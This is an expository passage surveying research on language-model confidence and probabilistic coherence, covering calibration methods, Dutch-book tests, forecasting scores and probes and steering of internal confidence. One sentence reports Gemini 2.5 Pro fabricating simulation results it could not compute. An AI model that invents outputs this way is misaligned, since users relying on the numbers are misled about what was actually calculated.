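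In one study, Qwen3-8B produced ten candidate answers to each of 1,000 trivia questions, and researchers used the P(True) method to measure its confidence in each candidate separately. At most one candidate can be right, so the ten confidences should add up to no more than 1, after allowing for answers that mean the same thing, but they often added up to more. Many of the questions that the model got wrong had totals near 0, which suggests that its confidence reflected its lack of knowledge. But others had totals so high that both the mean and the median total were higher for wrong answers than for right ones.

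Wang and Stengel-Eskin point out that this isn't strictly irrational, because someone's mention of a claim may be evidence for it. A user who asks whether an actor was born in 1980 probably has some reason to pick that year. In the experiment, though, the model had generated the candidates itself.

Their correction assumes that suggestibility inflates the model's confidence in all rival claims by the same factor. If c₀ is the model's confidence in its answer and c₁, c₂, … are its confidences in the rivals (the "distractors"), the corrected value is

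c₀ / max(1, c₀ + w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + …).

A separate small model sets the weights w. It gives less weight to a rival answer that repeats another rival or could be true alongside the main answer. If the total is below 1, the formula leaves the confidence unchanged.

Suppose a model gives 0.6 to its answer and to each of five distinct rivals. These sum to 3.6, so the corrected confidence is 0.6/3.6, or 1/6. A model that gives every candidate the same confidence therefore gets the maximum-entropy probability for that list. The correction depends on the list, as the norm does, so with ten rivals the same model would get 1/11.

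The full method averages this corrected confidence with the sampling frequency. The two can differ considerably. Qwen3-8B's most probable answer also had the highest P(True) on only 592 of the 1,000 questions. The table gives calibration errors for trivia and, in the last two rows, for obscure factual questions.

| Model | P(True) | Sampling frequency | Distractor method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.240 | 0.236 | 0.097 |
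| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.387 | 0.233 | 0.177 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.189 | 0.065 | 0.044 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.300 | 0.303 | 0.121 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.547 | 0.220 | 0.089 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.409 | 0.170 | 0.088 |

The distractor method's gain over P(True) is largest for GPT-4.1 on obscure facts, which fits the idea that models are most suggestible where they know least. More sampling doesn't achieve the same result. For Qwen3-8B, the distractor method with five samples and five rival answers was better calibrated than sampling 100 answers.

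The distractor method works less well when the researcher sees only the model's text. In that setting, GPT-4.1's calibration error was 0.161, and its score for telling right answers from wrong ones dropped from 0.786 to 0.605. This may explain why the method came last of ten in the comparison by Yang and colleagues, with an average of about 0.60 for both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They measured only how well each method separated right answers from wrong ones, but the distractor method mainly corrects overall overconfidence.

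A wrong suggestion can also raise a model's confidence. In an exploratory part of *The Civilization Framework* (2026), agents without the tools to check their answers stated an average confidence of 45.5% and were right 32.5% of the time. When they saw an incorrect answer first, their confidence rose to 69.2%, while their accuracy hardly changed, at 34.0%.

*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) reports that models from four open families were more confident in their fabrications than in their correct answers, with separation scores of 0.28 to 0.36. The small models Cacioli tested scored above 0.5 on trivia, so the reversal isn't universal and may depend on how the questions invite fabrication.

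A model's stated confidence can also mislead when the model doesn't answer the question. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) reports that models that respond "I don't know" or refuse to answer almost always state a confidence near zero. This is reasonable if the number means the probability that the non-answer is correct. But if a model writes "I don't know, 0%" when asked whether the number of stars is even, a program could record the 0% as certainty that the number is odd.

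### Intervals from several versions of a model

Researchers can also build intervals without asking the model for them. In *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026) fine-tune several LoRA adapters (small add-ons) for the same model. The adapters are trained on resampled versions of the same data with different training settings, so they differ in ways the data doesn't determine. The interval for each answer runs from the lowest to the highest probability that any adapter gives it.

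The system returns a single answer only if that answer's lower probability is above the upper probability of every alternative. If answer A has the interval 0.6 to 0.8 and B has 0.1 to 0.3, it returns A. If the intervals are 0.4 to 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.5, it returns both. Averaging the adapters' probabilities would hide disagreement, because adapters that each give a high probability to a different answer can have the same average as adapters that all give every answer a similar probability.

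Manchingal and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, the system committed to a single answer 73% to 91% of the time and was right in 89% to 98% of those cases. When the researchers corrupted the accompanying background text, the system committed less often, as it should, but it still did so 65% to 71% of the time, down from 87% to 92%.

These intervals measure how much token probabilities vary with the details of fine-tuning, which is only indirectly related to how much evidence the prompt contains. If all the adapters inherit the same misconception from the underlying model, the interval will be narrow and wrong. Its width also depends on the number of adapters, since adding one can widen an interval but never narrow it.

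### Prompts with no evidence

In *Elicitation Matters* (2026), models predicted the values of an unknown function from a few data points and a description in words. When the data were sparse, a correct description moved the predictions towards the right type of function and a wrong one moved them away. Even with no data, the predictions followed patterns, such as a straight line or a steady increase, that differed between models. These predictions were evidently not neutral, though a model might reasonably have learned that some functions are more common than others.

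*The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) finds that when the preceding text gives little information about the next word, the token probabilities of Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia models move towards the overall frequencies of words in their training data. This is a sensible way to predict text, but it doesn't spread probability evenly over the vocabulary. A model completing "the book in the box is" could favour a colour because people write about it often, which is poor evidence of the book's colour.

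Evenly spread probabilities are also hard for a network to learn. Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026), in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, show that storing a context with k equally likely next tokens takes about k times as much of a simple network's capacity as storing one with a single continuation. Training such a distribution is also slower and noisier. In *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models* (2024), Llama 3.3 70B gave uneven token probabilities to equally likely outcomes, favouring the option mentioned first in the prompt. An earlier, independent die roll also changed its predictions. A model can still write "1/6", because that answer is a single piece of text and doesn't require an even spread over tokens.

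*LLM-Prior* (2025) asked a model for a probability distribution over a coin's chance of heads. When told there was no information, the model gave a uniform distribution, which makes every chance equally likely and gives heads a probability of 0.5. When told that someone was quite confident the coin was fair, it gave Beta(5, 5), which peaks at 0.5. The model thus gave different answers for ignorance and for confidence in a fair coin, even though both imply even odds. But Beta(5, 5) expresses only weak confidence. After 70 heads in 100 tosses, it gives the next head a probability of 75/110, or 0.68, almost the same as the 0.70 from the uniform distribution. The test also used only a few textbook prompts, and the uniform distribution is the standard answer when there is no information.

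Models also treat known and unknown odds differently when choosing between bets. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) offered models a prize for drawing a red ball and let them choose between an urn with 25 red and 25 black balls and an urn with 50 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Most models almost always chose the known urn, a much stronger preference than people typically show. A model that assigned red a probability of 0.5 in both urns and chose only by expected winnings would not favor either one. The models may assign red a lower probability in the unknown urn, or they may be imitating the many published discussions of this problem.

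### A direct test of the norm

No published experiment seems to have directly tested whether language models follow the maximum-entropy norm, by giving a model partial constraints and comparing its stated probabilities with the maximum-entropy solution. *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same mathematics for another purpose. It calculates the highest entropy that a model's answers on a five-point opinion scale could have, given their average, but takes that average from the model's own answers rather than from evidence in the prompt.

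It also seems that no one has systematically tested whether models give a probability of 0.5 for claims like "the number of stars is even". The closest test is the set of unknowable questions in ConfidenceBench, but its instructions to the models defined 25 as a random guess.

An experiment could fill both gaps. It would need questions where the norm disagrees with other plausible methods, such as these:

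| Evidence in the prompt | Claim | Maximum entropy | Another method |
|---|---|---|---|
| A die's throws average 4.5 | The next throw is a 6 | 0.347 | 0.310 (straight line) |
| A die lands on an even number with chance 0.6 and above 3 with chance 0.7 | The next throw is a 5 | 0.210 | 0.280 (treating the two properties as independent) |
| An event's chance is between 0.7 and 0.9 | The event happens | 0.7 | 0.8 (midpoint) |
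| Two drugs have chances of 0.7 and 0.2 of passing their trials | Both pass | 0.14 | 0.10 (midpoint of the permitted range) |

*How Artificial Intelligence Leads to Knowledge Why* (2025) discusses dice with overlapping constraints like those in the second row. Someone would have to calculate the solutions for hundreds of such questions. *A framework for general discrete probability calculations* (Topolnicki and Skibiński, 2026) describes software that could help. It takes general statements about probabilities and maximises entropy when they don't determine a unique answer.

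The researchers should replace the dice with invented devices and use new numbers, because a model may have memorised Jaynes's solution. They should run each question with and without an instruction to maximise entropy. If a model gives 0.8 for the third row by default and 0.7 with the instruction, it can maximise entropy but doesn't do so unprompted. If it gives 0.8 both times, it may be unable to maximise entropy.

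The two methods differ by only 0.037 in the first row, so telling them apart there would take many repetitions. If a model's answers have a standard deviation of 0.05, the average of thirty independent answers would have a standard error of about 0.009, which is small enough.

For claims without evidence, half of the prompts should use the word "even" and half "odd". A model that gives 0.6 for both is suggestible, while one that gives 0.6 for "even" and 0.4 for "odd" is biased toward "even". The experiment could also compare a coin described as fair with one that has no description. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) varies its prompts about games of chance in this way. Some prompts should also offer "insufficient evidence" as an answer, as *When Confidence Fails* (2026) does for clinical questions after removing the correct option. This would show how often a model gives a number only because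 the prompt requires one.

### Forecasts of events that haven't happened

Forecasting tests models on questions whose answers nobody knows yet. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) compares forecasts of the 2026 Nobel Prize in Physics, made before the announcement. The prize went to Francis Halzen for his work on the IceCube Neutrino Observatory. Only Branchus, the paper's own system, listed him, with a probability of 0.01 in one of its three runs.

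| Forecaster | Brier score | Highest probability given to anyone |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 1.064 | 0.10 |
| Branchus | 1.130 | 0.14 |
| Kalshi (a prediction market) | 1.309 | 0.24 |
| GPT-6 Pro | 1.317 | 0.28 |

The score sums the squared errors over all candidates and treats anyone unlisted as having a probability of 0. A forecaster who named nobody would have scored 1, better than every forecaster in the comparison. A forecaster who gave Halzen a probability of 0 scores 1 plus the sum of the squared probabilities it gave to other people. The ranking therefore mostly reflects how little probability each forecaster put on the wrong candidates.

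One surprising result can't show that the bolder forecasts were unreasonable, even though it seems to favour spreading probability thinly. If John Pendry, GPT-6 Pro's favourite, had won alone, the model would have scored roughly 0.76. Someone who gave 0.01 to each of 100 physicists would score 0.99 if the winner was on the list and 1.01 if not, so an even spread avoids a large loss but gains almost nothing.

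Larger collections of forecasts are more informative. *Foresight Arena* (2026) cites Brier scores, where lower is better, from ForecastBench, a test of yes-or-no forecasts about real-world events. Superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, scored 0.096, the general public 0.121, and the best language model without access to other people's forecasts 0.136. These figures date from 2024, so they are weak evidence of how current models compare with people. But that model still did much better than the 0.25 it would have scored by always giving a probability of 0.5.

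Prompts may contribute to this. In *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), for example, the instructions warn models that both overconfidence and "reflexive hedging" will cost them.

Much of the improvement over a Brier score of 0.25 could also come from base rates, without any knowledge of the individual events. If only a fifth of the events on a site happen, always stating 0.2 gives a score of 0.16. A model that applied the maximum-entropy norm to the text of each question alone would state 0.5 and score 0.25, because it would ignore what it had learned in training about how often such events happen. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) compares models' forecasts for 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket with base rates to check whether the models improve on them.

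## Do a model's stated probabilities fit together?

Computing a Brier score requires knowing the outcome, so researchers can't use one to check a model's probabilities about the number of stars. But they can ask the model for the probability that the number is even and, in a separate conversation, for the probability that it is odd. If the two probabilities don't add up to 1, they are inconsistent, whatever the true number is.

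### Bets with a guaranteed loss

Suppose a model gives a claim a probability of 0.7 and its negation 0.5, and will buy or sell bets at matching prices. It will then pay 70 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true, and 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is false. Someone can sell the model both tickets for $1.20. Exactly one will pay out, so the model loses 20 cents whether or not the claim is true. Philosophers call a set of bets with a guaranteed loss a Dutch book.

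The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti published the general result in 1937. A set of credences in finitely many claims comes from a single probability distribution if and only if no set of bets priced at those credences guarantees a loss.

One half of the theorem is easy to prove. If the credences come from a distribution, each ticket's price equals its average payout under that distribution. The average profit on any set of bets is then zero, so the bets can't lose money in every possible case.

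The other half of the argument uses geometry to find the losing bets. On a graph with the probability of the claim on one axis and the probability of its negation on the other, the coherent pairs form a straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The point (0.7, 0.5) lies above this line. The shortest path from the line to the point raises both probabilities equally, so the losing bets are an equal number of tickets on each side. With more claims, the coherent probabilities form a solid with flat faces. A flat surface separates this solid from any point outside it, and the direction perpendicular to that surface again gives the bets.

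*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes measuring incoherence by the largest profit a bettor can guarantee when the face values of all the tickets add up to $1. In the example, the bettor sells half a ticket on each side and makes 10 cents. This profit also measures how far the credences are from being coherent. Lowering each credence by 0.1 gives the nearest coherent pair, 0.6 and 0.4.

Moving to that pair also improves the model's accuracy. The sum of its two Brier scores (lower is better) falls from 0.34 to 0.32 if the claim is true, and from 0.74 to 0.72 if it is false. Predd and colleagues proved in 2009 that for any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set scores better in every possible case.

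Coherence doesn't determine which probabilities a model should state when evidence is sparse, since 0.95 for "even" and 0.05 for "odd" is coherent. But it does restrict how a model can use the maximum-entropy norm. A model that applies the norm once to a single list of possibilities always gets coherent probabilities, because the result is a distribution. If it instead applies the norm separately to each question, it can give "red", "blue" and "black" a probability of 1/2 each, which is Keynes's contradiction. A bettor could then sell the model $1 tickets on all three colors for a total of $1.50, and at most one would pay out.

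### Three kinds of confidence

Matta and colleagues tested whether three measures of confidence (stated confidence, P(True) and sampling frequency) could come from a single distribution. Their main model was Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, an open reasoning model. They sampled 16 answers to each question and grouped them by meaning.

The normalisation test used 1,500 factual questions. For each question, the researchers added up the model's confidence in each different answer it had produced and measured how far the total was from 1. The other two tests used questions with two steps, such as "Where was the director of this film born?" In the conjunction test, confidence in the answer to the whole question should equal confidence in the correct director multiplied by confidence in the birthplace once the prompt has named that director. In the entailment test, confidence in the answer to the whole question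 should not exceed confidence in the answer to the second step alone, because the second step is easier.

| Measure (lower is better, except in the last row) | Stated confidence | P(True) | Sampling frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance of the total from 1 | 5.055 | 4.132 | 0 |
| Average error in the conjunction test | 0.060 | 0.268 | 0.257 |
| Calibration error (root mean square) | 0.778 | 0.700 | 0.251 |
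| Separation of right from wrong answers | 0.559 | 0.596 | 0.825 |

A distance of 5 means that the model typically gave high confidence to several conflicting answers to the same question. Yet stated confidence did best in the conjunction test. Both results occurred because nearly all the stated values were close to 1. If a model states 1 for the whole question and 1 for each step, the conjunction rule holds because 1 = 1 × 1, and the entailment rule holds because 1 is not greater than 1. Such a model fails only the normalisation test, since six conflicting answers at 1 add up to 6. Sampling frequencies can't fail that test, because the shares of the 16 answers always add up to 1.

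In the entailment test, the model was more confident about the harder question in 31.0% of cases when confidence was measured by sampling frequency, but in only 4.9% when it was measured by confidence scores, which stayed near 1. Matta and colleagues interpret the 31.0% as real incoherence that the scores had hidden.

I think that goes too far. Suppose a model is 90% sure that Bob directed the film and knows that Bob was born in Paris. It will answer "Paris" with about 90% confidence. If the next prompt reveals that the director was Jane, whose birthplace the model doesn't know, its confidence should fall. The test counts this drop as a violation, but the model has learned something. Matta and colleagues argue that the harder question entails the easier one by construction, but that is true only for a model that already had the right director in mind. The same problem affects the conjunction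 test.

Chance also matters with only 16 samples. If the true frequency were 0.8 for both questions, the harder one would have the higher sampled frequency about 40% of the time. Matta and colleagues report that the drops in confidence were often substantial, which chance explains less well. Their smaller tests on other models found violation rates of 14% to 40% across the five with results. The standard errors imply that each rate rests on only about 14 to 40 questions.

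One of the smaller models, Llama 3.2 3B, had a calibration error of exactly 0 for stated confidence, and its totals were always off by exactly 1. Apparently it got every question wrong and stated a confidence of 0 every time. This isn't incoherent either. A total above 1 is a contradiction, but a total below 1 can leave room for a right answer that the model never produced.

Matta and colleagues found that methods that improve calibration have mixed effects on coherence, though they conclude that these methods leave incoherence unchanged. Telling Llama 3 8B to think step by step reduced its calibration error from 0.271 to 0.212 and its conjunction error from 0.244 to 0.144. It barely changed how much the model's confidence varied when they reworded a question (0.498 before, 0.488 after). A version of Llama 3.1 70B with further preference training was slightly better calibrated than the original,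 but its conjunction error was 15% higher.

### Separate chats and a single chat

Users usually ask related questions in different conversations, where the model can't see its earlier answers. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested how much this matters by asking three models for the probabilities of related events in 30 forecasting scenarios, first in separate chats and then in a single chat. Some scenarios described the same event in two ways, some divided the possible outcomes into groups, and some compared an event with a broader one.

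With separate chats, a bettor could guarantee a profit in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. In a single chat, the share dropped to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. These shares count violations regardless of size.

Filbry and colleagues infer that the models can apply the rules of probability but don't keep the same beliefs from one chat to the next. The single-chat result is weaker evidence about beliefs than it looks, because a model that has written 0.7 for a claim can get the probability of the negation by subtraction. For example, a model that gives 0.6 to whichever of "even" and "odd" comes first, and 0.4 to the other, would be coherent within each chat but would contradict itself between chats if the order changed.

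In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) measured the size of the violations for 15 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model saw a stock's last 60 daily returns and gave probabilities for 14 events concerning the next day's return, with a separate session for each event. In one example, a model gave 0.4000 to a return in one range, 0.3833 to a return in the adjacent range, and 0.8167 to a return in either. The first two add up to 0.7833 rather than 0.8167, so a bettor could guarantee a profit of about 1.1 cents per dollar of face value.

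The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. A bettor could make 20 cents from a model whose probabilities for a claim and its negation added up to 1.4. Brier scores varied far less, from 0.197 to 0.216, though the more coherent models also tended to be more accurate.

Most of the follow-up experiments used GPT-OSS-120B. When Andrews and Sarkar asked about all 14 events in one prompt, its incoherence almost disappeared. Random variation wasn't the main cause of the incoherence, because 95% of the model's answers were identical in all five repetitions. Irrelevant remarks from the user could raise incoherence tenfold, and even a mention of the user's morning coffee had a measurable effect. The largest increase came from a note by someone who admitted to knowing little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of "around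 70%". Such a note may pull the probabilities of both a claim and its negation towards 70%, when they should sum to 100%.

In another variation, GPT-OSS-120B's probabilities for a single trading day two, five or ten years ahead were three to four times as incoherent as those for the next day. About three months of past returns reveal little about one day in 2035, so the result may mean that the model is less coherent when evidence is sparse. But the prompts for distant days were longer and more complicated, which could also explain the difference.

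### Updating on evidence

A model can state coherent probabilities at one moment and still fail to update them correctly when evidence arrives. Filbry and colleagues tested updating in worlds of fictional proteins. The prompt gives each protein's starting probability and how likely every experimental result is for that protein. The model then sees some results and has to calculate the new probabilities.

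In one case, four proteins started with equal probabilities. The measured value practically ruled out two of them and was about 29 times as likely under the third as under the fourth, so the correct probabilities for the third and fourth were 0.967 and 0.033. Without reasoning, Gemma 4 31B correctly favoured the third but gave 0.643 and 0.357. With reasoning switched on, it wrote out the calculation and got the exact answer.

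Models answering without reasoning typically drifted far from the correct probabilities after a few experiments. Their final probability for the true answer was at least 30 percentage points lower than that of an ideal Bayesian that chose its own experiments. Recent models with reasoning stayed very close to the correct values, apart from arithmetic slips.

A harder version has no formula for the answer and requires a simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for one but could not run code, so it made up the results. It gave 0.847 to a protein whose correct probability was 0.261. When the researchers let it run code, it wrote a working simulation and gave that protein 0.266.

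Filbry's team also used the game of 20 questions, where the correct probabilities come from the model's own estimates of how likely each answer is for each animal. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B gave probabilities that were mostly consistent with its estimates for up to ten questions.

These are good results for strong models, but both tasks supply the starting probabilities. The protein prompts state them, and the guessing game's procedure makes every animal on the list equally likely at the start. The experiments therefore show that a model can do the arithmetic when given a starting distribution, but they don't test which one it would choose by itself.

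### Negations and narrower claims

Many claims about history or science are not known to be true or false. Freedman and Toni (2025) collected 517 of them in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, such as the claim that left-handed people have a slightly higher average IQ than right-handed people. For each claim, they prepared a negation, a narrower version and a broader version. A model's probabilities for the claim and its negation should add up to 1, and the model should give the narrower version a lower probability than the original and the broader version a higher one.

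None of the seven models reliably gave probabilities that fit together. With a simple prompt, GPT-4o's probabilities for a claim and its negation added up to less than 90% or more than 110% in 59% of cases. It gave a narrower version of a claim a lower probability in 66% of cases, and a broader version a higher one in 74%. Averaged across all seven models, the first figure was 72%, the second 58% and the third 72%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made little difference. These models date from 2024 and most of them are small, so the results probably overstate the problem in current systems.

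A model fails the comparison with narrower and broader claims if it gives two versions of a claim the same probability. A model that stated 50% for everything would therefore pass every negation test and fail all the other comparisons. A model would do this if it applied the maximum-entropy norm to each claim separately. The narrow, original and broad versions of a claim together divide the possibilities into four cells. If the model applied the norm to these cells instead, giving each the same probability, the three versions would get probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, which pass every test.

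More recently, Li, He and Li (*Beyond Calibration*, 2026) tested Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe that answers yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions with a probability instead of text. Each of their 160 items had three possible labels, exactly one of them correct, and they asked separately whether the label was X and whether it was not X. For comparison, they put the same questions to Qwen3.8-27B with reasoning off, once reading the token probabilities of "yes" and "no" and once asking it to state a probability.

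| Result for 480 pairs of questions | Jev | Qwen, token probability | Qwen, stated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance of the sum from 1 | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| Average sum | 1.05 | 0.74 | 1.05 |
| Pairs with "yes" favoured both times | 31 | 4 | 47 |
| Pairs with "no" favoured both times | 1 | 196 | 10 |

Jev was the most coherent, but its errors were still about five times what random variation between repeated requests would produce. They were largest at moderate probabilities. The sum differed from 1 by 0.142 on average when Jev's probability for a label was within 0.2 of one half, compared with 0.018 when the probability was within 0.1 of 0 or 1. Probabilities near 0 or 1 leave less room for error, but the pattern remained after Li and colleagues allowed for this. This suggests that Jev may be less coherent on questions with little evidence, where the probability should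 usually be moderate. Qwen's token probabilities were about equally incoherent at every level of confidence.

When Li's team asked Jev about each of the three labels separately, its probabilities added up to 1.14 on average. A model that treated each question as an even choice between yes and no would reach 1.5, so Jev's error is a milder form of the one Keynes described. Asking about all three labels in a single multiple-choice question removes the excess, because Jev's output for such questions always adds up to 1. But the probability of each label differed by 0.09 on average between the two formats, so a program that mixes them would combine inconsistent numbers.

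Not every model has this problem with negation. Li and colleagues cite a comparison with human judges in which GPT-5's probabilities for a claim and its negation added up to almost exactly 1.

### Incoherent beliefs or unfaithful reports

When a model fails one of these tests, its credences may be incoherent, or they may be coherent but misreported. Matta and colleagues suggest using reworded questions to tell the two apart. If confidence stays the same across rewordings and still breaks the rules, the credences themselves are probably incoherent. In their data, though, stated confidence was stable largely because it was stuck near 1, and sampling frequency shifted by 0.163 on average between two wordings of the same question.

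The Qwen results suggest that at least some of the incoherence comes from the reports. Qwen's token probabilities for a claim and its negation added up to less than 1, while its stated probabilities added up to more than 1. One set of credences can't do both, so at least one of the two methods misrepresents whatever credences the model has. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* finds it useful to describe highly capable models as having beliefs, which is some reason not to conclude from incoherent reports that a model has none. A program that combines the numbers will make the same bad decisions whatever the cause of the incoherence.

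By de Finetti's theorem, passing a coherence test means that some probability distribution fits the reported numbers. Many distributions may fit them, and the model needn't represent any of them. Even someone who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% tomorrow is coherent, as Andrews and Sarkar point out. The result also depends on which claims the researcher included. If the only question is whether the number of stars is even, any answer from 0 to 1 will pass. Adding claims can reveal more incoherence but can't remove any.

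Intervals can avoid a guaranteed loss more easily than single probabilities, because we only need to be able to pick one number from each interval so that the numbers are coherent together. The intervals 0.6 to 0.7 for a claim and 0.5 to 0.6 for its negation fail because even their lowest values add up to 1.1, which is more than 1. Giving the interval from 0 to 1 for every claim always passes. That suits someone who knows nothing about any of the claims, but it also lets a model pass without ever committing itself.

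### Training against the bettor

Andrews suggests using the guaranteed profit as a penalty in training. A developer would generate sets of related claims, ask the model for probabilities, calculate the largest guaranteed profit from betting against them, and penalise the model by that amount. The developer doesn't need to know which claims are true, so the method would work for star counts as well as for trivia. The penalty also covers every implication of the probability axioms for the chosen claims, whereas earlier work on consistency mostly checked selected rules. Andrews presents it as an addition to other training, because coherent probabilities can still be badly wrong.

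Some incoherence may come from learning to predict text. In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) considers text by two authors, one who always asserts a claim and one who always denies it. If each has a recognisable style, a perfect text predictor will give the claim a probability of, say, 0.7 after a prompt in the first style and 0.3 after a prompt in the second. A bettor could then buy a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true for 30 cents and sell it for 70, a guaranteed profit of 40 cents. More data or a larger model won't remove the gap, because these are the correct probabilities for predicting what the author will write next. They become a problem only when a user treats them as probabilities that the claim is true. The argument covers training on text alone, and later training could correct the difference.

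Dragonevskiy then trained small models against a bettor that searched for guaranteed profits. The bettor's profits from claims and their negations fell by a factor of about 100, and the improvement carried over to a more complex logical pattern that was not in the training. But in half of the runs, the model collapsed into giving uninformative answers. Such answers are an easy way to avoid losses, since a model that always states 0.5 never loses money on a claim and its negation. Adding a calibration term to the training objective prevented the collapse without reducing accuracy on the tasks.

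The results for a larger model, with 7 billion parameters, were less reassuring. Its measured incoherence was close to zero, but it was almost completely certain on most items. Dragonevskiy attributes part of its apparent coherence to this extreme confidence. A model that gives "even" a probability of 0.99 and "odd" 0.01 would incur no penalty from the bettor. A calibration term can correct such answers on questions that someone can check, but the question about the stars has no outcome to train on.

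## Where confidence is held inside a model

A model's stated probabilities may misrepresent its credences. Researchers can examine an open model's internals directly, reading every number the network computes and changing those numbers while it runs. Several studies from 2026 use this access to trace where stated confidence comes from.

### How a probe works

A language model represents each token of text by a list of numbers, usually several thousand, called activations, and revises this list at each layer. A probe is a small, separate classifier that uses only one such list to predict a property of the text, such as whether a statement is true. Herrmann and Levinstein compare probing to inferring from a brain scan whether a person believes a claim.

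A linear probe, the simplest kind, multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose a network had only two activations per token, and for true statements the first tended to be high and the second low. A probe with weights of 1 and −1 would then give true statements higher scores. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far a statement's activations lie along it. Researchers fit the weights on examples with known labels, then test the probe on new ones.

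Probes often find information that is missing from a model's answers. Cacioli tested how well Gemma 3 4B's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The model's stated confidence scored 0.55, while probes on its activations scored between 0.62 and 0.84, depending on the layer and token they read.

### One direction for accuracy and another for stated confidence

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, trained one probe to predict a model's accuracy and another to predict its stated confidence. For the accuracy probe, they prompted the model to solve each problem and didn't mention confidence. The probe used the model's activations before it wrote anything to predict how often it would get the question right in 50 attempts. For the confidence probe, they prompted the model to rate its chance of solving the problem, but not to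 solve it. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probes explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy and 85% of the variation in stated confidence on test questions.

The researchers then compared the two sets of weights by cosine similarity, which is 1 for directions that point the same way, 0 for those at right angles and −1 for opposites. The similarity stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Two random directions in a space of about 3,600 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.02 of zero, so the two sets of weights were hardly more aligned than random directions.

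Probe directions at right angles don't prove that stated confidence and accuracy are unrelated. If one probe reads only the first activation and another only the second, their weights are at right angles, but their predictions still agree whenever the two activations rise and fall together. Miao and Ungar also compared sets of ten directions for each quantity, and the angles between them were again close to those for random sets. But a different method, which takes the difference between average activations in high and low cases, gave a cosine similarity of up to 0.26. Stated confidence may therefore be loosely related to accuracy.

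When the prompt asked for both a rating and a solution, the same method gave a cosine similarity as low as −0.63. Miao and Ungar attribute this reversal to interference from reasoning about the problem. Reasoning in the written solution can't have caused it, though, because their prompt asked for the rating first and they read the activations before the model had written anything.

The researchers tested whether the confidence direction affects what a model writes by changing the activations directly, a technique called steering. They added notes encouraging different levels of confidence to the prompt, then subtracted the average activations in low-confidence cases from those in high-confidence cases for the same question. Adding a multiple of this difference to the activations while the model wrote its confidence rating raised the rating, and subtracting it lowered the rating. On mathematics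 questions, Mistral 7B's average confidence was 64.7% without steering, 99.0% with the strongest upward steering and 23.1% with the strongest downward steering.

They then used the accuracy probe to choose how strongly to steer the model on each question. If the probe predicted a success rate of 30%, they applied the amount of steering that usually produced a stated confidence of 30%. The table gives the calibration error on mathematics questions, in percentage points.

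| Model | Without steering | With steering | Reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.9 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 35.1 | 3.3 | 10.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0 | 10.7 | 3.4 |

The paper describes the improvement as 4- to 7-fold, although its figures range more widely. The result shows that these models' activations contain useful information about accuracy that their stated confidence leaves out. But the better numbers come from the probe, which learned from questions with known answers. A developer could show users the probe's prediction directly, an option the main comparison doesn't include.

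### Confidence stored beside the answer

A model could compute its confidence only when asked, or compute it while processing the answer and retrieve it later. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested these two possibilities in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, mainly on trivia questions with Gemma 3 27B.

Their experiments rely on the fact that a token's activations cannot depend on later tokens. The request for a confidence rating came after the answer, so the activations at the line break immediately following the answer could not reflect that request. If changing those activations shifts the rating in a predictable direction, the network has probably already computed something like confidence by that point. The researchers tried four such interventions.

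| Intervention at the line break | Effect on stated confidence |
|---|---|
| Add a high- or low-confidence direction | It rose or fell accordingly |
| Replace the answer's activations with averages, then restore the line break's original activations | It collapsed, then partly recovered |
| Replace the line break's activations with an average over other questions | The rating was partly disrupted |
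| Insert activations from a question with a different confidence level | It moved towards that question's level |

The last intervention is the most informative because the question and answer stayed the same, so the line break must have carried information about confidence that could be moved from one question to another. Swaps between questions with similar confidence had no such directional effect. The same interventions on the next token did almost nothing.

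Interventions at the line break worked best around layers 21 to 26, while those at the position where the model writes its rating worked best after layer 30. This order fits the idea that the model stores its confidence beside the answer and retrieves it later.

To trace the retrieval, Kumaran's team blocked the final position from reading certain earlier tokens. With a short prompt, blocking access to the line break changed the rating in about 21% of cases, against about 10% for a control token. Blocking direct access to the question and answer had no more effect than the control. With a longer prompt, blocking access to the line break also made no difference, perhaps because the information had reached the final position through the hundred or more tokens in between. The team therefore describes retrieval as the dominant but not the only mechanism in these settings.

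The stored signal also contains more than the answer's token probabilities. Activations at the line break explained 38% of the variation in stated confidence, while six measures based on token probabilities together explained 10%. A probe has an advantage over six measures because it can combine thousands of activations. But interventions at the token just before the answer, where the model predicts the answer's first token, also left stated confidence unchanged.

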